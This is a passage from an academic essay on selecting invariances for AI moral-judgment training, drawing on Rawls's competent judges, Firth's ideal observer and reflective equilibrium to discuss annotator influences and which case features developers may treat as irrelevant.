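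The description of the judges raises a similar problem. They need sympathetic knowledge of human interests, so someone who cares nothing about animals can qualify. They must also consider each person's interests as carefully as their own, which someone who puts loyalty to family above fairness to strangers might reject. Rawls defends his choice of traits by arguing that, unlike race or class, they help people gain knowledge or make fair decisions. This is convincing for intelligence and factual knowledge but less so for sympathy, because showing that sympathy improves moral judgments requires some way of recognising better ones.

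In Roderick Firth's 1952 account, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine each one vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise an ordinary person. Because the observer knows all the non-moral facts, Firth does not have to say which ones are relevant. Annotators, however, read short descriptions, and whoever writes a description has to choose which facts to include. The requirement to be dispassionate is also disputable, since some people think that love or anger helps them see what matters.

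Both accounts work best for influences on the judge. Developers can protect annotators from pressure, pay them the same whatever they answer, and give them the facts and enough time, all without deciding which verdicts are right. These measures may not be enough, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman told philosophers to reflect and the order of cases still affected their judgments. Rawls and Firth leave it to the judges to decide which features of the case itself to ignore, so a developer who followed them would try to collect better labels rather than impose invariance.

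### Revising the list

Rawls later used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the process of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. A developer could revise a list of nuisance variables in the same way. Suppose the list includes whether a promise was public, and the trained model excuses a politician who broke a pledge to thousands of voters as readily as someone who broke a private promise. If this seems wrong, the developer can treat publicity as a nuisance only for promises that nobody relied on. In the example with four features, this change increases the number of possible sets of verdicts from 256 to 4,096.

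A model that wrongly ignores a feature still passes a test of invariance to that feature. Comparing its outputs with those of a model trained without the invariance penalty can help find such errors, but people have to judge the cases where the two models differ. Garg and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they examined the toxic comments that only the uncorrected classifier had caught.

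Those judgments are also moral, so revision doesn't remove the circularity, but it does let the developer start without a correct list. A firm judgment about the politician can correct a hasty rule about publicity, much as the courts in Burton's account work out what a rule means by comparing cases. Developers may still end up with different lists. One who sees nothing wrong with the verdict on the politician would keep the original declaration, and each developer's list could fit their own judgments.

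### Influences outside the item and features inside it

The circularity argument is weakest for passing influences outside the item, such as question order, screen layout or an annotator's mood. Random assignment works even when nobody has named the influence, which weakens the first premise. The second premise is true only in a weak sense, because treating these influences as irrelevant requires no view about lying or killing.

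Annotators' lasting beliefs are also outside the item being labeled, but they are harder to dismiss as irrelevant. If annotators misunderstand a tweet because they don't know African American English, Rawls's requirement that judges know the facts is enough to justify correcting the mistake, but discounting the influence of racist beliefs takes a moral judgment.

Wording is a feature inside the item, but it can be an exception to the second premise. Two descriptions that state exactly the same facts about an act should get the same verdict, and whether they state the same facts is mostly a question of language. This applies to spelling mistakes and many paraphrases, but not always to replacing "killed" with "let die".

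Both premises hold for most other features inside the item, such as a person's age, an identity word or the narrator's remorse. Writing a list of relevant features, such as Crome's, requires similar knowledge. The developer therefore supplies some of the moral knowledge, and how much depends on how disputed the declaration is and how many cases it covers.
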